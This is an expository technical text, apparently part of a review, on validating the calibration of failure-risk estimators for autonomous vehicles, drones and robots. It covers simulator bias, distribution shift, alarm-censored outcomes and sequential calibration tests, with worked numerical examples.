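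A judge model that labels both the training and the test replies, as ProbGuard's does, has the same effect. If the judge misses two thirds of the unsafe replies of some kind, the training and test targets will both be 0.02 where careful readers would find 0.06.

An older study illustrates what a check inside one simulator can establish. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, estimated a simulated car's collision rate from a diagram that links threats, such as a stopped vehicle ahead, to a collision through a series of barriers, such as the driving network and the emergency brake. For each threat, the estimated rate is

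collision rate = threat rate × P(network fails to slow the car) × P(brake fails to prevent the collision)

The probabilities depend on weather, camera faults and other conditions, and the researchers estimated them from simulated drives. They then compared the estimated rates with the collisions in 608 one-minute drives. For estimates of up to one collision per minute, the best-fitting line was

observed collisions = 0.848 × estimate + 0.159

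Over all the drives, the slope was only 0.520. Hartsell and colleagues conclude that the method overestimates when the rate is above 1. But the line above also implies that the lowest estimates were too low, since an estimate of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.33 collisions.

The comparison is a useful test of the formula, which assumes that the barriers fail independently. It cannot test the simulator, CARLA, because CARLA produced both the barrier probabilities and the collisions.

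### The spacecraft challenge

A computed target can be wrong even when it comes from real measurements. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Abay and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 competition for which the European Space Agency (ESA) released data on close approaches between satellites and other objects. Teams predicted the final collision risk from warning messages issued at least two days before the closest approach. ESA computed this final risk from the last message, which gave both objects' positions and velocities and the uncertainty in them, so the target was an estimate and not an observed outcome.

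Actual collisions could not have served as the target. Only 30 of the 15,321 close approaches had a final risk of at least one in 10,000. Even at a risk of one in 1,000 each, those 30 would have produced an average of 0.03 collisions.

Only 12 of 97 teams beat a simple rule that repeated the latest known risk, with a floor just below one in a million. For close approaches with a final risk of at least one in a million, the winning team's predictions were typically off by a factor of about four, compared with five for the simple rule. These figures measure how close the predictions came to the risk ESA computed. If the messages had misstated the uncertainty and made every final risk ten times too low, a team that predicted all of them perfectly would have understated the danger tenfold.

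The ranking also depended on how the organisers chose the test cases. High-risk approaches made up about 7% of the test set but 3% of the training set. The winning rules, which raised many borderline risks, scored 0.56 on the test set against 0.69 for the simple rule (lower is better). On the training set they scored 1.08 against 0.80, so they would have lost.

### How reference models go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that simulated driving tests rely on approximate models of the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle. Four kinds of error are especially relevant to risk.

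A reference model can be wrong because it leaves out a state variable. Suppose a runway model omits whether the runway is wet. One landing in ten is on a wet runway, with a risk of 0.11, and the others have a risk of 0.01. The model gives every landing the average risk, 0.02. An estimator that uses camera images showing rain might correctly output 0.11, but comparing it with the model would give an error of 0.09. Skurka and colleagues withheld variables and found that such a model can also lose its guarantee against understating the risk.

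A simulator with the wrong noise model can give the wrong risk. Suppose a camera system misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car hits the pedestrian if the system misses five frames in a row. If the simulator treats the misses as independent, the risk is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But low sun can blind a camera for several frames. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the risk is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.04, even though the camera still misses 10% of frames overall. Real data contain many such effects. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of systems in which vehicles share sensor data, lists GPS drift and communication delays, and cites a fall of up to 40% in detection precision when a system moved from simulated to real data. This fall in precision does not show how much the collision risk changes.

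A reference model can be wrong because its road users behave unrealistically. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) computed how often a following car would hit a remotely driven vehicle that brakes after losing its connection. In the selected traffic scenes, the collision rate rose from about 10% to 86% when the assumed reaction time increased from 1 to 2.5 seconds and the braking assumptions also changed, so the reference risk depended largely on the assumptions about drivers. Moss, Gupta and colleagues warn in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021) that an estimated failure probability is only as accurate as the model behind it, and that this accuracy is hard to ensure when several road users interact. The details of simulated crashes can also be unrealistic. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), cars from competing crash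 generators were much more likely to touch the curb before a collision than cars from the paper's own generator, which is designed to imitate human reactions.

A reference model estimated from too few samples can understate the probability of a dangerous transition. If the transition occurs once in 50 recorded visits to a state, the model assigns it a probability of 0.02. But if the true probability were 0.06, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing the transition at most once in 50 visits.

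### Simulated and real failure rates

Several recent studies ran the same robot controllers, called policies, in simulation and on real robots. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds simulated scenes from real ones. Its published success rates imply these failure rates for three policies on two tasks:

| Task | Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishware | π₀ | 0% | 66% |
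| Stacking dishware | π₀.₅ | 0% | 36% |
| Stacking dishware | GR00T N1.6 | 60% | 100% |
| Storing a marker | π₀ | 52% | 96% |
| Storing a marker | π₀.₅ | 40% | 80% |
| Storing a marker | GR00T N1.6 | 68% | 100% |

Real and simulated success rates differ by an average of 47 percentage points for stacking dishware and 39 for storing a marker. Yet their correlations are 0.88 and 0.92, which the researchers count as good agreement. A correlation is unaffected by any constant shift or change of scale, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1. A high correlation is acceptable for choosing the better of two policies but useless for checking an estimated risk of 0.02, because a reference error of nearly 0.5 would hide almost any mistake.

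Much of the field focuses mainly on rankings. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explicitly prioritizes preserving rankings and failure patterns over matching success rates. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, reports a correlation of 0.989 between a learned video simulator's scores and a real leaderboard of eight policies. It also describes a video model that had a correlation of 0.86 but underestimated actual success.

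A reference model can also overestimate success. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the learned simulator than on the real robot. The researchers consider this harmless for comparing policies, but a reference with this bias understates the risk of failure.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgical robots, reports a more suitable measure, the mean bias error:

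mean bias error = (1/N) × Σ (simulated success rate − real success rate)

A positive value means the simulator is too optimistic on average. Engineers also need the individual differences, because opposite errors cancel in the average.

Small numbers of real trials make all these differences uncertain. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) used 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 real trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 30% to 70%. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which used 16 to 27 episodes per version of a policy, attributes part of its mismatch to these small samples. But chance alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as 66 points.

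Paired figures for road vehicles are harder to find. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that the open-source driving software Autoware would crash about once every 240 miles in simulation, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The study gives no real crash rate for the same software, so the simulator's error is unknown. The simulation also gave the software perfect information about surrounding objects, so it left out an important cause of real crashes.

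### Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate risks

Developers often judge a learned simulator by how closely it predicts the next positions of a robot or vehicle. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this accuracy goes with success in practice. A simulated drone had to reach a goal in 100 scenes with obstacles. Its controller planned each movement with a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts where the drone will go in response to possible commands.

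Four world models with correct inputs had median errors between 2.6 and 32.8 centimetres when predicting the position one second ahead. The drone succeeded in 68 or 69 scenes with each model, so the twelvefold difference in prediction error had no detectable effect on the success rate.

The researchers then gave one of the models false values for the drone's mass and thrust without changing the drone itself:

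| Mass and thrust given to the model | Median prediction error | Successes in 100 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 8.2 cm | 69 |
| Mass 10% too low, thrust 10% too high | 74.7 cm | 17 |
| Mass 10% too high, thrust 10% too low | 61.0 cm | 8 |

Of the two faulty conditions, the one with the smaller median prediction error had the lower success rate. The difference in success was similar when averaged over three trained models, 18 against 8. The largest prediction errors ranked the two conditions correctly. This may be because a single large error near an obstacle can cause a crash, while the median reflects only the typical error.

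This evidence comes from one simulated drone, and it is indirect because it measures how well a controller performs with a model, not whether the model's failure probabilities are right. But it is a good reason to validate a reference model on failure rates and large errors as well as average prediction error.

### Checking the reference where failures are common

The most direct remedy is to compare the reference with real outcomes for events frequent enough to measure, such as near misses. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this to simulated traffic in which each driver has some probability of overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. The researchers adjusted these probabilities until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched five years of crash data from Michigan.

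That adjustment partly explains the match. A stronger test would set the probabilities using data from some years or cities and predict crashes in others. Even a successful prediction would support only the model of human drivers, because Michigan's records contain no information about a new vehicle's cameras and software.

A model can also be right about common events and wrong about rare ones. It might predict near misses well but exaggerate how quickly cars stop on ice, and so understate how many near misses become collisions. Testing the rare events directly is again difficult because there are so few failures. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that a small real sample with no failures can seem to confirm a simulator that is wrong. If the true risk is 0.002 per drive, for example, 500 drives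 have a 37% chance of containing no failure, which would match a simulator in which failures never happen.

### Building the reference independently

A separate team can build the reference with different data, physics software and driver models, or use a different judge for the test replies. This weakens the correlation between the reference's errors and the estimator's, so a close match is stronger evidence that the estimator is well calibrated. If there is a large gap, we still can't tell from it which of the two is wrong.

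Models built independently can still share errors. *SimFoundry* also tested policies in an older simulator, PolaRiS, where most performed poorly. An engineer could have seen from the disagreement between the simulators that something was wrong, but the policies performed worse in both than on real robots. Two driving simulators could also share an error if both based their driver behaviour on the same crash records.

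Min and colleagues' drone study shows how a shared input can hide an error. In strong wind, a separate module estimated the wind from the drone's recent movements and passed the estimate to the world model. Both used the same values for mass and thrust. With correct values, the drone succeeded in 67% of scenes. When the researchers gave false values only to the wind module, success fell to 49%. When they gave both the same false values, success returned to 67% because the error in the wind estimate largely offset the world model's error.

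That cancellation helped the drone, but it would hide the fault when engineers compare an estimator with a reference. Min and colleagues recommend recording where each input comes from and which modules use it. Engineers can do the same for an estimator and its reference, then change one shared input at a time to see whether the gap between them changes. They should test errors in both directions, because the cancellation was less complete when the false values went the other way.

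### Bounding the gap between simulation and reality

The detection condition requires a value for B. Zhao and colleagues propose obtaining one by dividing the gap between the simulated and real failure rates into the simulation's sampling error, the simulator's bias and the real test's sampling error. More runs reduce the sampling errors, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

In their invented example, 17 of 500 real drives and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones include a near miss, which gives rates of 0.034 and 0.0225. The difference is −0.0115, with a standard error of

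√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) = 0.0088

The simulator passes only if there is 95% confidence that the difference is below 0.02. At first the confidence is only 83%, so it fails. After an improvement, 58 of 2,000 simulated drives include a near miss, and the simulator narrowly passes.

The example then increases the number of simulated drives to 50,000, which puts the near-miss rate between 0.0269 and 0.0298. This narrow interval describes only the simulator, and the rate in the real drives, 0.034, lies outside it. With the permitted difference of 0.02 added on both sides, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.05. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more than absolute error and that their normal approximation breaks down when failures are rare.

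A limit on the overall difference also does not limit the error in each situation, because a simulator's daytime and nighttime errors can cancel. To get a value of B for night drives, engineers have to compare real and simulated night drives.

### Combining a few real outcomes with many simulated ones

Engineers can also use real trials to correct the simulated failure rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference*. They repeat each real trial in simulation with the same object and starting position, and run many more simulations without a real counterpart. The corrected rate is

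corrected rate = average simulated outcome + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome) over the pairs

Suppose 2% of 10,000 simulated landings fail. In 100 paired landings, 6 fail in reality and 2 in simulation, a difference of 0.04 in the failure rate. Adding this difference to the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, which removes the error in the earlier worst case.

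The gain in precision depends on whether the simulator fails in the same trials as the real system. If both simulated failures match real ones, the standard error is 0.020, compared with 0.024 for the 100 real landings alone. If neither matches, the standard error rises to 0.028, and the engineer would have had a more precise estimate without the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot arm that picked up and placed objects. They scored partial as well as complete success and used 60 paired evaluations in each experiment:

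| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would help little, because the 60 pairs limit how accurately the researchers can estimate the simulator's bias. These gains are modest, but the intervals remain valid even when the simulator is poor, provided that the trials are a random sample of the conditions of interest. An alternative method that uses *control variates* sometimes gave narrower intervals. However, in a test where a second simulator stood in for reality, its intervals contained the true value less often as simulations were added.

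*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction for fine manipulation tasks. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) extend the approach so that engineers can inspect the results after every real trial and stop at any time without invalidating the interval. Their examples so far are all synthetic.

The method estimates an average, so checking calibration requires a separate correction for each group of similar estimates. To check estimates near 0.02, engineers need paired trials from situations that received such estimates. The correction can still be wrong when failures are rare. If the simulated risk is 0.0002 and the true risk is 0.0006, there is a 96% chance that 60 real trials contain no failure. If the paired simulations contain none either, the correction is zero and the simulator's wrong estimate stays unchanged. A valid 95% upper limit on the true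 risk would still be about 0.05.

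## Whether a passed check still holds in operation

Held-out episodes and paired trials come from particular places, seasons and tasks. A calibration check compares estimates with failure frequencies, which depend on the situations that occur. An estimator calibrated for one population of situations can therefore be badly wrong for another. A difference between the situations in the check and those in operation is called *distribution shift*.

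Suppose engineers check a landing monitor on 10,000 summer landings and find that it is perfectly calibrated. In winter the runway is often icy, which the monitor's camera cannot see. The monitor gives the same estimates in the same proportions, but landings at each estimate fail twice as often:

| Estimate | Landings | Summer failures | Winter failures | Winter gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 | 160 | 0.01 |
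| 0.10 | 2,000 | 200 | 400 | 0.10 |

The ECE rises from 0 to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028, while discrimination hardly changes. With an alarm threshold of 0.15, the monitor raises no alarm for 2,000 landings whose risk is now 0.20. Doubling every estimate would correct the error, but the engineers can detect the error only from winter outcomes, because the estimates look the same as in summer.

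### Reweighting a record for a known shift

Calibration can also fail when the mix of situations changes, even if no situation becomes more dangerous. Suppose an estimator assigns a risk of 0.03 to each of 1,000 drives. Failures occur in 18 of the 900 daytime drives and 12 of the 100 night drives, 30 in total, so the estimate is right on average. If the operator then runs half of its drives at night, the failure rate rises to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.07.

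Engineers can predict this from the old record by giving each drive a weight:

weight = share of such drives in operation / share in the record

The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for a daytime drive and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night drive. The weighted failure rate is (18 × 0.556 + 12 × 5)/1,000 = 0.07, so the estimate of 0.03 is too low for the new schedule. The result depends heavily on the 12 night failures, so its standard error is about 0.016, three times that of the unweighted rate.

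To calculate the weights, engineers need to know how common each kind of situation is in operation, which they can learn from logs that don't record outcomes. But the original record must contain every kind of situation that occurs in operation, because weighting can't make up for a missing kind, such as night drives. The risk within each kind must also stay the same. The icy runway example violates this condition unless the record includes ice as a feature.

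If only the proportions of failing and safe cases change, and the cases within each group look the same as before, engineers can correct the predicted odds instead, as with the artificially balanced racing-car data.

### Forecast images and adaptation without labels

A predictor can also cause a shift in its own inputs. In the forecast-then-judge predictors, small forecasting errors build up over many steps, so the judge receives distorted images unlike those it was trained on.

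In their 2025 study, Mao and colleagues tried to correct this by adapting the judge to each image without asking anyone for the right label. The method, called MEMO, works as follows:

1. Make several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast.
2. Average the judge's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" over the copies.
3. Adjust the judge's parameters by one small step that makes this average more decisive, meaning closer to 0 or 1.
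4. Classify the image with the adjusted judge.

The researchers tested this on the simulated racing car, the simulated cart and pole, and a physical Donkey Car, a small camera-driven car that had to stay in the right-hand lane of a two-lane track. For each system, one test set contained 500 strongly distorted forecasts with manual labels, and another contained 500 forecasts with a mix of familiar and distorted images. The table gives the share of unsafe images that the judge classified as safe. Mao and colleagues call these errors false positives, although in an alarm system they would be missed dangers.

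| System | Images | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Distorted | 52.78% | 7.07% |
| Racing car | Mixed | 23.53% | 4.37% |
| Cart and pole | Distorted | 21.51% | 16.72% |
| Cart and pole | Mixed | 9.88% | 10.03% |
| Donkey Car | Distorted | 18.25% | 9.15% |
| Donkey Car | Mixed | 6.05% | 5.42% |

Adaptation helped greatly on the racing car and halved the misses on distorted images from the physical car. The evidence that it helped on the pole is weak, because the improvement is about 12 images if half of the 500 distorted images were unsafe, and there was no improvement on the mixed set. On ordinary images, adaptation slightly increased the misses for all three systems.

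Better forecasting models also partly changed the earlier finding that forecasting did worse at long horizons. At 180 steps on the racing car, the best forecast-then-judge predictor had an F1 score of 79.0, against 75.1 for the best single network. The other three forecast-then-judge predictors scored below all four single networks.

These results concern labels and do not establish that adaptation improves probabilities. The ECE values in the study compare predictors before and after recalibration, not with and without adaptation. There is also reason to expect adaptation to make probabilities worse. Suppose the copies of an image give an average safety chance of 0.7, and 70% of such images are safe. The estimate is right, but the adaptation step pushes it towards 1, which makes the probability less accurate while leaving the label as "safe".

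Calibration was already harder on the physical car. After recalibration, the eight predictors had ECEs between 0.03 and 0.24 at 90 steps. On the simulated racing car, none exceeded 0.05 even at 180 steps. One likely reason is that the physical car had less data. The researchers labelled just over 10,000 images for it and collected 420,000 samples for the simulated car.

### What the guarantee covers after the judge has changed

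Mao and colleagues also attach an error bound to each estimate. They sort validation cases into bins, repeatedly resample each bin, and use conformal prediction to bound the gap between the mean safety chance and the observed frequency. The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, so a safety chance of 0.90 becomes a range from about 0.81 to 0.99. In tests of all three systems, the observed error fell within the bounds at least 96% of the time on average.

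The proof assumes a fixed predictor and new samples drawn in the same way as the validation samples. Adaptation changes the predictor, so a bound computed for the original judge does not apply to the adapted one. If the judge returns to its original parameters after each image, as the update formula suggests, engineers can treat adaptation and classification together as one fixed procedure. They can then run it on labelled validation images and compute a new bound, which is valid for new images drawn in the same way.

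This remedy fails if the adjustments accumulate from image to image, because the judge's output then depends on everything it has processed before. It also does not cover a new environment. Mao and colleagues suggest that the ranges will widen when the car follows an unfamiliar path, but the width depends only on the bin the estimate falls into. If an unfamiliar path receives a confident estimate, it gets the same range as a familiar path with that estimate. Without new labels, the engineers cannot tell whether the range is still wide enough.

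### Failure predictors on new tasks

Robots that follow written instructions face a more obvious shift whenever someone gives them a new task. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested a monitor called VLA-TuG on such tasks. It reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action policy, which turns images and instructions into movements, and produces a failure score at each step. The score need not be a probability, because the guarantees come from the alarm threshold. The researchers choose a threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps the false-alarm rate below one limit and the share of failures detected in time above another. If the calibration data support no such threshold, the method abstains.

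From these two limits, Podolinsky and colleagues derive a lower bound on *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct. If α is the false-alarm limit, β the detection target and π the share of runs that fail, then

precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

The bound is 71% with α = 0.20, β = 0.35 and failures in 58% of runs, which is roughly the share in the paper's simulated calibration sets. If only 10% of runs fail, the bound drops to 16%, even though the monitor detects failures and raises false alarms at the same rates. An operator who relied on the 71% figure would misjudge what an alarm means on an easier task.

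The researchers ran 14 experiments in simulation, holding out individual tasks, combinations of familiar elements or entire skills. On new runs of familiar tasks, both limits held in every experiment for which the method found a threshold. The table gives the results on unfamiliar tasks:

| False-alarm limit | Detection target | Experiments with a threshold | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Precision bound held |
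|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 100% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 100% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 70% |

The precision bound failed in some experiments where entire skills were new. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute this to a change in the share of failures, π, and write that using the new tasks' own π removes most of the misses. This correction made the bound hold in every experiment at the 40% limit, but at the 50% limit it only reduced the share of experiments where the bound failed from 70% to 60%. The false-alarm rate had exceeded its limit in most of those experiments, so correcting π alone could not make the bound hold.

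The older conformal methods did worse, keeping false alarms within the limit in 0% to 50% of experiments on unfamiliar tasks. VLA-TuG did better partly because its false-alarm rate started further below the limit. At the 20% limit, its average rate on familiar tasks was 10.4%, against 19.2% for one of the older methods, so it could rise more before exceeding the limit. The comparison also includes all 14 experiments for the older methods but leaves out those in which VLA-TuG abstained.

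On a real robot arm, the researchers could not obtain joint guarantees for most runs. They recorded 399 attempts at eight tasks, but after dividing the data they had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration in each run. If a threshold raises no false alarm in 14 successes, a single test at 90% confidence can show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 15%. The paper's procedure searches from 40 starting points and divides the permitted error among them, which raises that bound to about 35%.

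Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to make the calibration data more like the situations the policy will face. They add distracting objects, reword the instructions, run the policy again and include these runs in training and calibration. Adding the runs only to the calibration data raised the area under the detection curve from 0.55 to 0.66 for the policy π₀-FAST on a real robot, and from 0.26 to 0.34 for another policy, π₀. These areas cover only the thresholds tested, so a value below 0.5 does not mean that the monitor did worse than chance.

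This supports collecting varied calibration runs. The method improves detection, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts and may still fail on changes unlike those they added.

### When an alarm hides the outcome

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest tracking the share of failures with a moving average during use. This works only while nobody acts on the alarms. If a robot stops whenever its monitor warns of a collision, nobody can tell from the log which of those runs would have ended in a collision.

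Take 1,000 moments at which a car's monitor estimates a 0.10 risk of a crash within ten seconds if nobody intervenes. The estimate is perfect, so 100 of these moments would lead to a crash. But the estimate rises above the alarm threshold in some of the runs during those ten seconds, and the car stops:

| | Would have crashed | Would have been safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, car stops | 80 | 50 | 130 |
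| No alarm | 20 | 850 | 870 |

The log contains 20 crashes. An engineer who counts the stopped runs as safe gets a failure rate of 20/1,000 = 0.02, so the perfect estimator appears to overstate the risk fivefold. Leaving out the stopped runs gives 20/870 = 0.023, which is still too low because the runs that would have crashed were the most likely to be stopped. Counting every stopped run as a crash gives 0.15, so the log alone shows only that the true rate is between 0.02 and 0.15.

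Recalibrating on this log would be dangerous because it would lower estimates of 0.10 to about 0.02. Later alarms would become rarer, and the car would have crashes that it now avoids. The definition of the failure event has to specify whether the car keeps going or the alarm system may stop it. The rate of 0.02 is correct only if the alarm system may stop the car.

One remedy is a silent trial, in which the monitor records its alarms but nothing responds to them. Every run then has an observable outcome, but the trial is acceptable only if failures do little harm or another safeguard prevents them. If a safety driver takes over before a crash, what would have happened without the takeover is again unknown.

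Alternatively, the system can ignore a small random share of its alarms. If it ignores one in ten, about 13 of the 130 stopped runs continue and about 8 of them crash. Each of these crashes counts ten times, because it represents ten runs that received an alarm. The estimated rate is (20 + 8 × 10)/1,000 = 0.10, as it should be, with a standard error of about 0.03. The system must choose which alarms to ignore purely at random, with a probability the engineers know. Ignoring alarms could be reasonable for a robot that might drop a plastic cup, but not for a car that might hit someone.

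For severe failures, engineers can restart the logged state in a simulator with the alarm switched off and count how many runs end in a crash. They need the complete state, including the positions and speeds of other road users, and any error in the simulator will affect the result. Replaying the recorded movements of the other cars is not enough, because those drivers were reacting to a car that stopped.

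### Testing whether interventions come at the right time

A simulator also lets researchers run the same episodes with and without an intervention. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRACE* with a robot that follows a person through simulated buildings among others who look similar to that person. A small network estimates collision risk from 84 inputs, such as the person's apparent distance and the robot's planned movement. When the network's risk score exceeds 0.868, a gate cuts forward speed to 25% and sideways speed to 60% for that step.

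Slowing down might reduce collisions regardless of when it happens. The researchers therefore compared the gate with a constant mild slowdown, with slowdowns at random times, and with a gate that used the risk score from 37 steps earlier. The table gives averages over five trained versions of the robot's policy, each tested on the same 1,380 episodes:

| Intervention | Steps affected | Episodes ending in a collision |
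|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.78% |
| Constant mild slowdown | 100% | 13.67% |
| Random timing | 1.6% | 13.67% |
| Delayed risk score | 0.8% | 14.00% |
| Risk gate | 1.6% | 9.83% |

The random control is the most informative because it intervened as often as the gate and achieved almost nothing. The delayed control intervened only half as often, so it is a weaker comparison. Together they are good evidence that the score identifies dangerous moments.

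Lyu and colleagues state that their score is not a calibrated probability, so their results are not evidence of calibration. The score averaged between 0.36 and 0.39 over all steps, although only about one episode in ten ended in a collision. One likely cause of this gap is that they oversampled the steps before collisions when training the network.

Their repeated runs also show why a single restart cannot establish what would have happened without an alarm. When they evaluated one unchanged policy several times, only 75% to 78% of episodes ended the same way in any two evaluations. To measure this variation, they ran pairs of evaluations with identical settings alongside the main comparison. The gate lowered the collision rate by 3.77 percentage points, while evaluations with identical settings differed by an average of 0.29 points.

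The effect did not hold when the sensor changed. The original gate used the simulator's own detection of people. When the researchers replaced this with a learned detector, retrained the risk network and chose a new threshold, the collision rate fell by only 0.22 points, which was no more than the difference between identical pairs.

A software change that altered the format of one group of inputs cut the gate's interventions from about 1.5% of steps to 0.18%. Over 10,000 steps, that means 18 interventions instead of about 150, so an engineer who tracks the alarm rate can notice such a fault without any outcome data. But the alarm rate would not reveal the problem on icy runways, where the estimates stay the same and only the failures increase.

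### Checking repeatedly during use

To detect that kind of shift, engineers have to keep comparing estimates with outcomes. Repeating an ordinary test on a growing record produces too many false reports of miscalibration. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten equally spaced two-sided tests have about a 19% chance of at least one false report, and the chance approaches 100% as testing continues indefinitely.

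A *sequential test* allows a check after every episode. To look for risks that are twice as high as estimated, an engineer starts with a score of 1. For each new episode with an estimate p, the engineer multiplies the score by

- 2 if the episode fails
- (1 − 2p)/(1 − p) if it does not

With p = 0.1, each failure doubles the score and each safe episode multiplies it by 0.89. If the estimate is right, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.8/0.9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The engineer can therefore check the score after every episode and report miscalibration as soon as it reaches 20, while keeping the total false-alarm rate to at most 5%. If the true risk is 0.2, the score takes about 75 episodes on average to reach 20. Chen and Weng's comparison of real and simulated trials relies on the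 same principle.

Each episode enters with its own estimate, so one score can combine drives with different risks, provided that every p is below 0.5. The guarantee has conditions of its own:

- The monitor must fix each estimate before the outcome is known.
- The log must contain the outcome of every episode in the test, so runs stopped by an alarm need one of the remedies above.
- Each estimate must be right given the earlier outcomes. Neighbouring time steps from one crash would break this condition, as would a storm that causes several failures in a row without raising the estimates.

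The test detects a change more slowly after the estimate has been accurate for a long time. After 100 episodes in which an estimate of 0.1 was right, the score is typically about 0.025. If the risk then doubles, the score has much further to rise, and the test takes roughly twice as long to detect the increase. Engineers can reset the score to 1 every month and raise the reporting limit from 20 to 240, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole year below 5%. Detection then takes about 130 episodes from the start of a month, so a fleet that completes fewer episodes a month should reset less often.

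Sequential testing still depends on observing failures. If the estimate is 0.001 and the true risk is 0.002, the score takes between 8,000 and 9,000 drives on average to reach 20. About 17 of those drives end in failure, which is far too late if the failures are crashes. Engineers can apply the same test to near misses, which happen more often, but they need a monitor that also estimates the risk of a near miss. They must assume, too, that whatever makes crashes more likely makes near misses more likely.
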